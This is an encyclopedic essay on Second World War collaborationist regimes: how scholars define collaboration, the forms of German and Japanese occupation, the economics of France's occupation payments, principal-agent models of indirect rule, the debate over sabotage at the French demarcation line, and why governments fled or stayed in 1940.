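# Collaborationist regimes and the incentives of leaders under occupation

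## What is a collaborationist regime?

A collaborationist regime is the government of an occupied or dominated country that cooperates with the conqueror, whatever its motives. The term refers mainly to regimes of the Second World War. Japan overran much of China from 1937 and most of Southeast Asia in 1941–42, and Germany took most of continental Europe between 1939 and 1942. The historian Roshwald estimates in *Occupied* that hundreds of millions of people came under some form of Axis control. In many of these countries, the conquerors governed with local help. Ministers, prefects and police chiefs stayed in office, or other local people replaced them, and local officials often signed the orders given to the population.

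Before the war, "collaboration" was a mild and mostly approving word for joint work in literature, science or administration. *Collaboration and Its Political Functions* (Digeser 2021) finds some earlier hostile uses on the left, where Italian critics called socialists willing to work with liberals *collaborazionista*, and "class collaboration" was a reproach. The wartime meaning came from France. Article III of the armistice of 22 June 1940 called on French administrative services to collaborate with the German military authorities "in a correct manner". On 24 October, Marshal Philippe Pétain, head of the new French state at Vichy, met Hitler at Montoire, and six days later he told the country by radio that he was entering the path of collaboration. He meant the word as a recommendation, but by 1943 newspapers were using it as an accusation, and it has largely kept that hostile sense since.

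Scholars still disagree about how much the word "collaboration" should cover. John Hickman's definition, one of several that Digeser collects, includes only citizens of a conquered state who voluntarily accept public office in a subordinate government set up by the occupier. The German historian Werner Röhr sets three conditions, which Večeřa (2024) adopts in *'Seidler's List'*. Collaboration must be a response to the occupation of one's own country; the collaborators must have a social and political base independent of the occupier; and the occupier must respect some of their short-term interests in return for full submission to its policy. The first condition excludes Germany's allies, and the second excludes paid police informers, who are merely the occupier's instruments. EHNE, a French online encyclopaedia of European history, applies the term much more broadly, to the governments of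 Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Finland, and even, to varying degrees, to those of neutral Sweden, Switzerland and Portugal.

Röhr's definition is tidier, but it fits poorly with a country such as Slovakia, which became a separate state in 1939 under German pressure and had its own ministers throughout. A definition that covers dominated as well as occupied countries includes such cases without counting every government that traded with Berlin as a collaborator.

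### State collaboration and ideological collaboration

Most later writing starts from a distinction between state and ideological collaboration that Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard political scientist, proposed in 1968. State collaboration, in EHNE's summary, is cooperation out of necessity to maintain public order and economic life, in which occupier and occupied both have an interest. A government or administration undertakes it to protect what it sees as the national interest. Ideological collaboration, which Hoffmann called "collaborationism", is collaboration by people who share the occupier's cause. A "collaborationist regime" in ordinary English need not be collaborationist in Hoffmann's sense. Pétain's government is the standard example of both a collaborationist regime and state collaboration.

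Hoffmann divided state collaboration further, into involuntary and voluntary. Involuntary collaborators acted from what he called a "reluctant recognition of necessity": the Germans were running the country and there was no avoiding them. Voluntary ones went further than they had to and justified it by the national interest, for instance the survival of the French economy or of French culture. (Accounts differ on the exact layout. EHNE places the division inside state collaboration; History News Network's *How History Will Judge the Complicit*, an excerpt from an essay in *The Atlantic*, makes it the first cut and lists ideological collaborators as a second kind of voluntary collaborator. The groups of people are much the same either way.)

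France had both involuntary and voluntary collaboration. The French historian Durand explains in *Collaborations politiques franco-allemandes pendant la deuxième guerre mondiale* that the armistice imposed a purely administrative cooperation on French officials in the occupied zone, who had to get the country running again and keep order. But the archives show that the French government had itself been seeking a meeting like the one at Montoire, and a new relationship with Germany, since the end of the summer of 1940. A prefect who reopened the roads under German supervision was collaborating involuntarily, while a minister who carried proposals to Berlin was doing so voluntarily.

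The ideological collaborators gathered in Paris. Marcel Déat, a former socialist, and Jacques Doriot, a former communist, led the two main parties there. They wanted a complete military, economic and political alliance with Germany, and a fascist France inside a fascist Europe. They found Vichy timid and called themselves "collaborationists" to set themselves apart from it. According to Durand, fewer than 1 per cent of the French ever joined such parties.

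Collaborators and collaborationists are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper, as Jacques Benoist-Méchin's career shows. In 1941–42 he was the secretary of state in Pétain's government responsible for political relations with Germany, so he negotiated on behalf of the French state. But he also believed, as Déat did, that French fascist militancy could help Hitler shake off the old conservative forces still in power in Germany, and even more so at Vichy. Durand asks which group he belongs to, but answers only that some men in the Vichy government stood for collaborationism or worked as hard as its champions for a close alliance. Jacobs, in *Cultivated Collaborator*, notes that scholars tend to be puzzled by Benoist-Méchin, a cultured man whose wartime career seems at odds with the rest of his life, and suggests that he may have been more consistent than they realise.

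Vichy officials also worked with the collaborationist parties in Paris. In July 1941 Fernand de Brinon, Vichy's delegate there, joined the party leaders to launch a legion of French volunteers that fought on the Eastern Front as part of the German army. Pétain did not help found it, but he publicly wished it well. The participants' views of themselves don't settle much either, since many of the most extreme collaborationists thought of themselves as patriots. Hoffmann himself was modest about his scheme and wrote that there seemed to have been "almost as many collaborationisms as there were proponents or practitioners of collaboration". His categories work fairly well for policies but less well for people, because one person could hold a state office and a fascist creed at the same time, or move from one position to the other as the war went on.

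### Forms of control

A local government's freedom to act depended first on how the conqueror chose to hold the territory. The options ranged from direct rule, in which the conqueror governs with its own officials, to indirect rule, in which it governs through local ones. The Slovene historian Mlakar sorts German practice into three types: annexation, civil administration and military administration. Client states with their own governments are a fourth type.

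Germany annexed Luxembourg in all but law. After a month of military administration, it joined the grand duchy to a neighbouring German province under Gustav Simon, a *Gauleiter*, or regional chief of the Nazi party. Simon declared that the country had ceased to exist, forbade the use of its name, brought in German law and banned French and Luxembourgish. He held a survey meant to affirm the inhabitants' German nationality, but 98 per cent of the answers were "Luxembourgish", and he annulled the survey. Individuals collaborated under this system, but no government remained that could do so.

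In the Netherlands, Hitler installed a civil administration under a *Reichskommissar*, or civilian commissioner, the Austrian Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart. The Dutch cabinet had left for London, so Seyss-Inquart worked through the secretaries-general, the highest civil servants in the ministries, who had stayed. "Civil administration" is a very broad label. Mlakar applies it to Norway and the Netherlands, but also to occupied Poland and Ukraine, where the Germans ruled without a national government. According to Roshwald, the Germans at first took over functioning national governments and administrations in Western Europe, but in much of the East they refused even token self-rule on racial grounds and went straight to exploitation.

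Belgium came under a military administration nominally commanded by General Alexander von Falkenhausen and run by his subordinate Eggert Reeder. Before leaving, the Belgian ministers authorised their secretaries-general to administer the country. The ministers then travelled through France to London and set up a government in exile, meaning one that has left its occupied country but still claims to be its lawful authority. The Germans held final authority, but the council of secretaries-general and other members of the traditional elite handled most economic, administrative and educational business.

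Slovakia was a client state. Jozef Tiso, a Catholic priest, headed a government with its own ministries and army, and its independence lasted as long as Germany found it useful. Durand classifies the unoccupied part of France similarly. France experienced every form at once. Germany annexed Alsace and the Moselle in practice, attached two northern departments to the military administration in Brussels, held the rest of the north and the Atlantic coast under military occupation, and left the south to Vichy until November 1942. According to the documentary collection GHDI, the occupied part covered three fifths of the country, including all the major industrial areas of the north.

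Denmark fits the scheme badly. Mlakar classifies it as a case of civil administration, but the king, parliament and cabinet stayed in place after the invasion of April 1940, and until August 1943 Germany dealt with them largely through diplomats, much as it would have with a client state.

Japan used a similar range of methods, drawing on a longer colonial history. It took Taiwan in 1895, annexed Korea in 1910, and created the puppet state of Manchukuo in north-eastern China in 1932. In the Philippines it began with a military administration and later granted mostly nominal independence. In Indochina it left the French colonial authorities in charge under its supervision.

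### What the law of occupation allowed

International law was written with the expectation that officials would go on working under an enemy army. The governing rule was Article 43 of the *Regulations Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), annexed to the Hague Convention of that year. Once authority has passed to the occupier, the occupier must do everything in its power to restore and ensure public order and civil life, as far as possible, and must respect the laws already in force "unless absolutely prevented". Only the French text is binding, as Dinstein (2011) points out in *The maintenance of law and order in occupied territories*, and the usual English version has "safety" where the French has *la vie publique*. In *Legislative Power of the Military Occupant under Article 43, Hague Regulations* (1945), the American government lawyer Schwenk argued that "civil life"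 is closer, citing the record of an 1874 conference in Brussels where the Belgian delegate explained the phrase as the social functions and ordinary transactions that make up daily life.

The difference matters for civil servants. An occupier that had to maintain daily life under the country's own laws needed registrars, judges, tax clerks and food inspectors who knew those laws. Sovereignty had not changed hands, so an official who went on applying Dutch or Belgian law was still administering his own country's law. Staying at work was therefore lawful in itself. Some governments, including Belgium's, had also told their officials to stay.

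*Law of Belligerent Occupation*, a 1944 teaching text from the US Army's Judge Advocate General's School, gives the occupier's view that local officials lose their authority when the occupation begins and carry on only with the occupier's consent, express or implied. The occupier may dismiss them, appoint others and require an oath that they will work conscientiously and do nothing to harm its interests. The text advises generally removing the highest officials and keeping their subordinates as far as practicable. It also cites an arbitral tribunal's finding that officials are kept on to secure normal community life, not to guarantee them employment or a salary.

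Article 43 was much less help to officials in deciding where lawful administration ended. Schwenk observed that "absolutely prevented" means nothing if taken literally, since an occupier is never absolutely prevented from respecting local law. Some standard of necessity has to be used instead, and jurists disagreed about which. Belgian courts disagreed too after the First World War, when they considered a German decree of August 1918 that had voided all purchases of vegetables still in the ground. The appeal court in Liège accepted the decree as an attempt to bring down exorbitant prices, while the appeal court in Brussels held that its aim was to starve the population. A town clerk in 1941 could hardly be certain which orders were lawful when judges had disagreed about a single decree even after the war was over.

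The French armistice went well beyond Article 43. According to the text reproduced on the war history website WW2DB, the French government undertook to support German regulations in the occupied zone "with every means" and to carry them out through its own administration. The armistice therefore put French officials to work on the occupier's orders, whereas the Hague rules bound the occupier and did not address officials' loyalties. After the liberation, national courts had to decide whether someone had gone further and committed treason.

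### The regimes at a glance

The dates in the table show when the listed authorities governed under German or Japanese control. The form of control changed in several countries during these periods.

| Country | Who governed | Form of control | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Marshal Pétain's government at Vichy | Client government in the south, military administration in the north; whole country occupied from November 1942 | July 1940 – August 1944 |
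| Norway | Reichskommissar Josef Terboven; Vidkun Quisling as minister-president from February 1942 | Civil administration | April 1940 – May 1945 |
| Denmark | King and coalition cabinets; senior civil servants after August 1943 | Own government under German supervision, then closer German control | April 1940 – May 1945 |
| Netherlands | Secretaries-general under Seyss-Inquart | Civil administration | May 1940 – May 1945 |
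| Belgium | Secretaries-general under Falkenhausen | Military administration; civil from July 1944 | May 1940 – September 1944 |
| Bohemia-Moravia | President Emil Hácha and a Czech cabinet | Protectorate under a German Reich Protector | March 1939 – May 1945 |
| Slovakia | Jozef Tiso | Client state; German troops moved in from August 1944 | March 1939 – April 1945 |
| Serbia | General Milan Nedić | Military administration | August 1941 – October 1944 |
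| Greece | Georgios Tsolakoglou, then two further prime ministers | Military occupation, shared with Italy (until 1943) and Bulgaria | April 1941 – October 1944 |
| Philippines | Jorge Vargas's executive commission; President José Laurel from October 1943 | Japanese military administration, then nominal independence | January 1942 – August 1945 |
| China (Nanjing) | Wang Jingwei; Chen Gongbo from November 1944 | Client government in Japanese-occupied territory | March 1940 – August 1945 |

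## Why does a conqueror want local officials?

An army can overrun a country in a few weeks, but someone then has to run its trains, collect its taxes, ration its coal and pay its police. The country's own officials already know how to do this. An occupying power that dismisses them must find thousands of replacements who speak the language, taking them from the front or from its own economy. If it keeps the local officials, it needs only enough staff to supervise them.

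### Supervising instead of governing

A small amount of German supervision had a large effect on French banking. According to *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006), the German military administration appointed a commissioner, Carl Schaeffer, to the Banque de France, the central bank, and made him head of a committee with broad powers over the whole banking sector. Bankers had few clear rules but understood that they should hold large amounts of French government debt, and a French law of June 1941 then required them to put their surplus funds into short-term bonds. These bonds rose from a third of the banks' portfolios in 1938 to 90 per cent by the end of 1943. French bankers, working under French law, were lending their depositors' money to a government that passed much of it on to Germany.

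Most economic administration worked similarly. Vichy kept control of economic policy almost from the beginning. Its laws generally applied on both sides of the demarcation line, the internal border between the occupied north and the unoccupied south, although they needed German approval in the occupied zone. French committees allocated raw materials, and French inspectors collected the taxes and became better at it. After Vichy revised a tax on farm profits in January 1942, the tax brought in over a billion francs that year instead of some 30 million. German inspectors probably could not have managed that in the French countryside.

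In the summer of 1944, the Germans struggled to run trains in France without French staff. In early August, German drivers and firemen got a few trains moving, mainly the last deportation transports, but the historian Christian Chevandier describes these as exceptions. In the two northern departments that the Germans governed from Brussels, railway workers had been slowing traffic since June, and a strike that began on 25 August brought it almost to a standstill. The Germans could not replace the strikers with their own personnel. Chevandier attributes this to another kind of sabotage, the unwillingness of French staff in every branch of the railway to help employees of the Reichsbahn, the German state railway. The strikers risked less than they would have in 1941, because Germany was already losing France, but the strike suggests that the Germans had depended on French railwaymen all along.

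### What France paid

Money was the most valuable thing the French administration delivered. Germany required France to pay the costs of its own occupation, and in 1940 set the charge at 20 million Reichsmarks a day, or 400 million francs, far more than the occupying army actually cost. The French negotiators protested that with so much money the Germans could "buy the whole of France". The exchange rate of 20 francs to the mark also overvalued the mark by 50 per cent or more, depending on the method of calculation, which made French goods cheap for German buyers.

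At first, the Germans could not spend it all. Francs piled up in their account, and in May 1941 they agreed to reduce the charge to 300 million francs a day. French protests and an offer of French shares in Polish and Balkan companies that Germany wanted also played a part. After the invasion of the Soviet Union failed to bring a quick victory, Germany mobilised its whole economy for a long war and soon drained the account. It raised the charge to 500 million francs a day from 15 December 1942.

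| Year | French payments (billion francs) | Share of French GDP (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (from June) | 81.6 | 19.5 |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8 |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9 |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5 |
| 1944 (until liberation) | 206.3 | 27.9 |

These totals, which Occhino and colleagues take from the historian Alan Milward, exceed the daily charge alone because they include trade credits that France gave Germany. The percentages are somewhat too high, since official GDP left out the black market, which one estimate puts at about 20 per cent of GDP on average. Adding that much to output in 1943 would lower that year's share from 55 per cent to about 46 per cent, still nearly half. After allowing for inflation, the payments came to 111 per cent of France's 1939 GDP. The indemnity that Germany imposed after the war of 1870–71 was 25 per cent of a year's GDP, and the reparations demanded of Germany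 after the First World War, on which it defaulted, were 83 per cent.

Milward also estimated that the revenue Germany drew from all the countries it occupied equalled 40 per cent of its domestic tax revenue, and that 42 per cent of this came from France. The revenue from France therefore equalled about a sixth of Germany's domestic tax revenue.

The Germans left the French government to find the money. The Banque de France advanced francs to the government and credited them to the German account, from which the Germans paid French suppliers. To stop the new money from driving up prices, French officials froze wages and prices and tried to draw the francs back by selling government bonds to the public and the banks. They called this the "circuit". Over the whole period, taxes, borrowing and newly created money each covered about a third of the cost. The Germans sometimes undermined the system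 by paying French workers more than French regulations allowed, and German soldiers bought heavily on the black market.

#### Estimating the burden

There are no reliable figures for total French consumption during the war. Occhino and colleagues therefore estimated the burden with a growth model, a simplified economy that let them compare the occupation with an undisturbed peace. In the model, identical households decide each year how much to work, consume and save, and they know in advance everything that will happen. Firms use capital *k* and labour *n* to produce output *y*:

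*y* = *k*^0.33 × (*An*)^0.67

Here *A* is the level of technology, which grows steadily. Output has four uses:

*y* = consumption + investment + net exports + government spending

In the model, payments to Germany count as government spending, so French households cannot consume or invest whatever the Germans take. Lower investment leaves less capital for later years, so the damage continues after the occupation. The economists then added the historical tax rates and removed prisoners of war and workers held in Germany from the labour force. They also kept real wages below the market level in three quarters of the economy to represent Vichy's wage and price controls.

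They measured the cost as the extra consumption households would have needed every year for twenty years to be as well off as in peacetime. They also introduced the wartime measures one at a time to see what each contributed. Government spending, mostly the occupation payments, cost 16 per cent of consumption. The loss of workers and prisoners cost 3 per cent, wage and price controls about 2.5 per cent, and higher taxes 1 per cent. All the measures together, including two small ones that reduced the cost, came to 20 per cent.

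The 16 per cent figure depends heavily on the choice to spread the loss over twenty years. The same total loss comes to 54 per cent of consumption over five years, or 7 per cent over an infinite future. So the figure does not mean that French households were still consuming 16 per cent less in 1960. When the economists let the labour market clear freely, output in the model stayed fairly level, whereas actual output collapsed. They got a realistic slump only by adding the wage controls, so the model's fit is partly a result of that choice. But rations also indicate a steep fall in consumption, and they don't depend on a model. In 1943–44 the bread ration was 70 per cent of the pre-war level, fat 31 per cent and meat 18 per cent.

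The political scientist Peter Liberman, whom Occhino and colleagues cite, argued in 1996 that Germany mobilised Western Europe's resources successfully because it could engage collaborators. This is plausible given what French banks and tax inspectors did, but we can't compare the payments France made with what Germany would have obtained by governing the country directly.

### The terms of the bargain

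Suppose a province can yield 100 a year. Governing it directly costs the conqueror 60 for officials and troops, which leaves 40. If local officials govern it, the conqueror pays only 10 for supervision and keeps 90.

But local officials have their own aims and can withhold some of what the conqueror demands. They might undercount the harvest to feed their own people, fail to find the workers they were told to supply, or keep some of the proceeds for themselves. If they withhold an amount *w*, the conqueror receives 90 − *w*, so indirect rule yields more than direct rule as long as *w* is less than 50.

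This gives each side a threat. The conqueror can take over the administration, stripping the officials of their posts and whatever they were withholding, and the officials can resign, leaving the conqueror with the 40 it would get from direct rule. If they are withholding 20, the conqueror receives 70 and would lose 30 if they resigned. If they are withholding 45, it would lose only 5. Officials who already withhold nearly all they can get away with therefore have little left to bargain with.

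The limit of 50 also changes with circumstances. If the conqueror needs its troops elsewhere and the cost of direct rule rises to 80, it will tolerate officials who withhold up to 70. But if an equally competent group of rival local politicians offers to withhold only 15, the conqueror has no reason to let the current officials withhold more, and their threat to resign is nearly worthless. Even without rivals, one prefect who resigns alone does the conqueror little harm. Most of the service would have to leave together for the threat to matter, and that is difficult to arrange under a military occupation.

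#### When the conqueror cannot see what officials do

The example assumes that the conqueror knows how much the officials withhold, but usually it can only guess. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acts for you but has different aims and you cannot see all they do. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models this problem for governments that rule through local authorities, with examples from the client states on the borders of the Roman Empire to the Chechen wars.

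In each period of the model, the ruling power (the principal) chooses whether to intervene. If it doesn't, the local authority (the agent) decides in private whether to take on the burden of trying to prevent disturbances such as riots or tax evasion. A disturbance of some size then occurs. Large disturbances are more likely if the agent made no effort, but they can also happen through bad luck, and the principal cannot tell which was the cause. If the principal does intervene, it suppresses disturbances itself and chooses how much force to use. Force hurts both sides. Neither side can make binding promises about the future.

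If the principal and the agent dealt with each other only once, the agent would make no effort, and the principal, expecting this, would govern directly with as little force as possible. Repeated dealings allow a better arrangement. The agent works hard because a large disturbance may bring on an intervention. The principal intervenes, although intervening is expensive, because the agent would otherwise stop trying. In this equilibrium the agent always makes the effort, so the disturbances that set off an intervention are bad luck, and the principal punishes an agent that has done its best.

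The interventions also have to end. A principal that could commit to a permanent takeover would threaten one, because that would frighten the agent most. Without that ability, it will accept the losses from harsh force only if it expects cooperation afterwards, and the harsher the force, the sooner cooperation has to resume. In the invented example, suppose officials are withholding 30, so the conqueror receives 60. Taking over for a year reduces this to 40. If the officials then return and withhold only 10, the conqueror receives 80 and recovers the lost 20 within a year.

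Padró i Miquel and Yared quote the strategist Edward Luttwak on the Ottoman Turks, who were too few to hunt down rebels themselves. The Turks therefore demanded that village chiefs and town notables hand the rebels over, and "a massacre once in a while" kept the threat credible for decades.

This describes Axis rule better in matters of public order than of money. Germany could demand 400 million francs a day and see whether the money arrived, so it could leave collection to French tax inspectors with little need to watch how hard they worked. Police work and labour recruitment were harder to judge, because an official who found too few workers might have been obstructive, incompetent or unlucky.

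Denmark fits part of the model. According to EBSCO's reference article on Denmark, Danes largely complied at first, but resistance and sabotage had reached high levels by 1943 and led to harsher German domination. For three years the Danish government had kept the country quiet with little German effort. That arrangement ended as unrest grew, and the cabinet fell in August 1943. The Germans would have found it hard to tell how much of the unrest the ministers could have prevented. The model also predicts a return to cooperation, but Germany never restored a Danish cabinet. The war ended less than two years later, which may have been too soon to test that prediction.

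The German move into southern France in November 1942 fits the model less well. Allied successes in North Africa prompted it, regardless of how well French officials had kept order at home. The model also has a single principal, whereas local officials in France dealt with several, and obeying one could easily mean failing another. Fritz Sauckel, who ran labour recruitment for Germany, wanted French workers sent to Germany. Albert Speer, the munitions minister, wanted them to stay and produce for Germany in French factories, and he protected the staff of selected plants from conscription.

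### Did indirect rule reduce resistance?

A conqueror might also want local officials because people are less likely to fight a government of their own countrymen. The demarcation line in France seems to offer a way to test this. In *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, Ferwerda and Miller (2014) used a regression discontinuity design to compare communes, the smallest units of French local government, on either side of the line. They argued that the line's exact position was arbitrary at the local level. If so, communes just north and just south of it should have been alike except in who governed them, and a sudden change in resistance at the line would be an effect of the form of rule.

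The comparison covered about 1,500 communes in the departments of Charente, Cher, Saône-et-Loire and Vienne. Ferwerda and Miller left out communes that the line cut in two, because they could not tell which side an attack had taken place on. In their data, communes within ten kilometres of the line averaged about 1.0 acts of sabotage on the occupied side and 0.4 on the Vichy side. They concluded that handing authority to Vichy had significantly lowered resistance. They attributed this to co-optation, arguing that groups that shared in power had less reason to resist, while violence was greater in regions dominated by groups that the regime shut out.

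Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, used this study to argue that a natural experiment is only as good as the historical research behind it. They objected that the line was not arbitrary. The Germans drew it partly to keep strategic railways, which they needed to move troops, inside the zone they controlled directly (Monteiro and Kocher, *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*). Railways are also targets for saboteurs. Within ten kilometres of the line, the average commune on the occupied side had 1,166 metres of double-track railway, against 508 metres on the Vichy side.

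To see whether this mattered, Kocher and Monteiro separated communes with double-track railways from those without. The table gives the average number of acts of sabotage per commune within ten kilometres of the line, using Ferwerda and Miller's counts. The first row can be calculated from the other two and the number of communes in each group.

| Communes | Occupied side | Vichy side |
|---|---|---|
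| All | 1.02 | 0.40 |
| With double-track railway | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| Without double-track railway | 0.12 | 0.09 |

When communes are compared with others of the same kind, the difference between the zones almost disappears, and chance could easily explain what remains. The overall averages differ because about a third of the communes on the occupied side had a double-track line, compared with one in eight on the Vichy side.

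The two teams also disagreed about statistical method. Ferwerda and Miller had fitted a separate regression line on each side of the border and measured the gap between the lines at the border. Kocher and Monteiro preferred to compare simple averages, because there was almost no data at the border itself, where 106 of the 119 communes centred within 2.5 kilometres had been left out. When they tried the regression method and accounted for railways, the zone made no statistically significant difference in 45 of 50 estimates, even at the lenient 10 per cent level. These estimates covered sabotage and armed attacks at various distances from the line. They also found some coding mistakes in the original study, including at least five communes that it should have excluded, but these hardly matter, since the two datasets agree on the zone of 97 per cent of communes.

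Ferwerda and Miller responded in a 2015 working paper, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*, before the critique appeared in its final form. On the published figures, Kocher and Monteiro have the stronger argument about sabotage. The original comparison didn't separate the effect of Vichy's authority from that of the railways, so it can't support the claim that indirect rule made people resist less.

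Indirect rule may still have had an effect. Kocher and Monteiro's own data include only 27 communes that had a major railway and lay within five kilometres of the demarcation line. Before the Normandy landings, those on the occupied side averaged 1.5 acts of sabotage, compared with 0.2 on the Vichy side. With so few communes, the difference could be chance, but it could also be real.

The line also divided the zones less sharply than the names "occupied" and "Vichy" imply. French officials administered both zones, and German troops were in both from November 1942. Roughly two thirds of the sabotage seems to have come after the landings of June 1944, judging by the averages for the period before them and for the whole war. By then the south had been under German occupation for a year and a half. At most, the study compares communes that had been under heavier and lighter German control, and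 most of the attacks came after that difference had narrowed.

The idea of co-optation has held up better than the comparison meant to support it. Monteiro and Kocher have since built a database of violent events from some 160,000 file cards compiled by French historians. Their preliminary results suggest that the number of political extremists in a place, on both the left and the right, shaped both resistance and German repression. They think this gives some support to the view that much of the violence was a war among the French, in which the right used German protection to attack the left and so drove it to take up arms. Ferwerda and Miller had also found more violence where the excluded groups were strong. A conqueror who governs through one political camp may gain its help but also give the other camp a reason to fight.

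## Why did some governments flee in 1940 while others stayed?

Germany could govern through a country's existing leaders only if they were still there after the invasion. In the spring of 1940, the governments it attacked had a few hours to a few weeks to decide whether to stay and deal with the Germans or carry on the war from abroad. The Danish king and cabinet stayed, while the Dutch queen and cabinet left. The Belgian ministers left, but their king stayed. The French prime minister also wanted to leave, but his commander-in-chief refused to cooperate and his cabinet broke up.

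Much of the French quarrel was about whether to seek a capitulation or an armistice. In a capitulation, a commander surrenders an army, but the state remains at war and its government can fight on with whatever it has elsewhere. An armistice binds the government, so its fleet, colonies and remaining troops must stop fighting too.

### The Dutch plan

The Dutch had prepared for an occupation. Roshwald explains in *Initial Choices and Conditions*, a chapter of *Occupied*, that the government of Hendrikus Colijn adopted instructions called the *Aanwijzingen* in 1937–38. Under these instructions, if an enemy overran the country, the head of state and the cabinet would go abroad, where they could conduct diplomacy and govern the colonies, much as the Belgian government had done in the First World War. The civil service would stay and keep working under the secretaries-general "in the interests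 of the population".

Under that phrase, officials were to stay only while their work served the population, and they had to judge when it had begun to do more harm than good. The plan rested on Article 43 of the Hague regulations, which assumed that an occupier's military needs were largely separate from ordinary civil life. By 1940 this was doubtful, because an army fighting a total war also wanted the country's factories, workers and railways.

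The condition soon proved hard to apply. On 28 August 1940 the Germans told the Dutch interior ministry to stop appointing and promoting Jews. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Removal of Jews from Dutch Government and Public Bureaucracies*, the secretaries-general discussed the order several times, protested, and agreed to carry it out in practice. They already met as a college to agree on a joint position towards the Germans (Nationaal Archief, *College Secretarissen-Generaal*), so they could have refused together. But "the interests of the population" was a poor guide when an order harmed one group and refusing it might disrupt services for everyone.

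The Dutch government's departure was more chaotic than planned. German airborne troops tried to capture the royal family in The Hague, but Dutch soldiers held them off. Queen Wilhelmina boarded a British destroyer on 13 May, meaning to join Dutch forces in the south-west, but the Germans were advancing too fast and she ended up in London. The prime minister, Dirk Jan de Geer, hesitated to leave, but several ministers, including Pieter Gerbrandy, overruled him. The Dutch commander, General Winkelman, fought on briefly after they had gone and then surrendered the army, as his government wished.

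De Geer thought Germany had won and wanted to negotiate a compromise. By the time he pressed for this, he was in London, where the queen and most of the cabinet opposed him, and going back would have been much harder than never leaving. Wilhelmina accepted his resignation in August, and Gerbrandy replaced him. In February 1941 de Geer returned to occupied Europe through Portugal and tried to start talks on a new arrangement between the Dutch and the Germans. His attempt failed, and the government in exile denounced him as disloyal.

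Wilhelmina's defiance suited her political ambitions as well as her principles. She had little influence in peacetime but gained a great deal with parliament suspended. She hoped to keep some of it after the war through constitutional reform, but was disappointed.

### Denmark and Belgium

Germany invaded Denmark early on 9 April, mainly as a stepping stone to Norway. Danish troops resisted for a few hours, and German soldiers were already in Copenhagen when the king and his ministers met. The government accepted terms that left it considerable autonomy, and the king, cabinet and civil service stayed at work. (King Haakon of Norway, whose country Germany attacked the same morning, refused German demands.)

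Roshwald regards staying as the obvious choice for Danish politicians. Their country had a tradition of neutrality and no prospect of winning, and the terms were mild. Mild terms also suited Germany, because the Nazis classed the Danes as racial equals and saw no need to use soldiers and officials to govern them.

In Belgium the king and the cabinet disagreed about whether to leave. Leopold III commanded the army in person. On 25 May the prime minister, Hubert Pierlot, and three colleagues met him at Wijnendale castle in Flanders and urged him to leave with them. He refused, saying he had to share the fate of his soldiers and his people. Three days later he surrendered the army and became a prisoner in his palace near Brussels. The ministers, by then in France, declared him unable to reign.

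Both sides could cite the First World War as a precedent. The Belgian cabinet had spent most of that war in France, but Leopold's father, King Albert, had stayed with the army in the last unoccupied corner of the country.

After France gave up in June, most of the Belgian ministers wanted to make terms with Germany and go home, but Germany did not want them back. Prime Minister Hubert Pierlot and his foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, reached London only in October. Like the Netherlands, Belgium then had a government in exile in London, but its king was a captive.

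### The French cabinet breaks up

France fought for six weeks and had no plan for defeat. Its prime minister, Paul Reynaud, led a centrist coalition that had Socialist support but many enemies on the right. To broaden his government, he made Pétain his deputy in May. He also put General Maxime Weygand in command of the armed forces, but both men turned against him.

A military decision narrowed Reynaud's choices early on. In late May, Weygand committed the army to holding a line along the Somme and the Aisne at all costs, and kept nothing in reserve for a retreat to North Africa. Bankwitz (1959), in *Maxime Weygand and the Fall of France*, argues that this also largely settled the political question of whether the government would leave. If the line broke, France would have little army left to move overseas. Reynaud saw the danger but approved the plan because he doubted that he could overrule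 his commander during a disaster.

After the Germans broke through, the French government left Paris on 10 June. At cabinet meetings near Tours on 12 and 13 June, Weygand requested and then demanded an armistice. He said he would refuse to leave French soil even if put in irons. Pétain read out a similar declaration, and several ministers came over to their side. One of them, Jean Ybarnégaray, explained that his military chiefs had spoken.

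On 15 June, with the government now in Bordeaux, Reynaud proposed the Dutch solution, in which the army would capitulate while the government went overseas. Weygand could remain in France if he wished. Weygand refused furiously. He regarded capitulation as dishonourable and suspected the politicians of trying to shift the blame for the defeat onto the army. He also rejected the Dutch comparison, asking what a prime minister, one of a hundred in seventy years, had in common with a hereditary queen. He refused again the next day, even with a government order to cover him.

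Camille Chautemps, another minister, had suggested asking the Germans what their terms would be. This appealed to undecided ministers, who could support an enquiry without voting for surrender. On 16 June the cabinet also received a British offer to unite the two countries politically, and reacted coldly. Ybarnégaray said he would rather see France a Nazi province than a British dominion. Reynaud resigned that day, and President Albert Lebrun appointed Pétain, who immediately asked for an armistice.

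Reynaud and his allies later suspected a military plot. Two judicial investigations after the war found none, and Bankwitz thinks none was needed. Weygand had disobeyed openly, and Reynaud had neither the power to dismiss him nor a replacement the officers would accept. On 11 June, Reynaud had sent Charles de Gaulle, then a junior minister, to sound out General Charles Huntziger about replacing Weygand, without success.

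Each side claimed to be the patriotic one. Reynaud argued that France had lost a battle but could still fight the war with its empire and navy. Pétain replied that leaving would be desertion, and that the government had a duty to stay and ease the people's suffering. His argument was powerful when about a fifth of the population had fled by road, according to History Today's *Vichy*. But the two policies also rested on different forecasts. If Britain was about to make peace, fighting on would only bring more suffering. If the war spread and Germany lost, an armistice would have cut France off from the winners. De Gaulle, who had flown to London, made the second forecast in a broadcast on 22 June, which few French people heard and even fewer agreed with.

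### What the armistice left France

French and German delegates signed the armistice the same day. Germany imposed the occupation and its costs, and kept well over a million French prisoners of war pending a final peace. France kept its empire, but its fleet was to disarm in port under German or Italian supervision. Germany promised not to use the ships for its own war.

Roshwald attributes the milder terms to the threat that France would fight on from North Africa, as Reynaud had wanted. Hitler could not reach Algeria or the French warships, and harsh demands might have driven both back into the war beside Britain. He left Pétain a government and an unoccupied zone to prevent that. The bargain held until November 1942, when the Allies landed in French North Africa and Germany no longer had much to gain from it. The prisoners gave Germany leverage over France, since any French government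 that broke with Germany had to consider what would happen to them.

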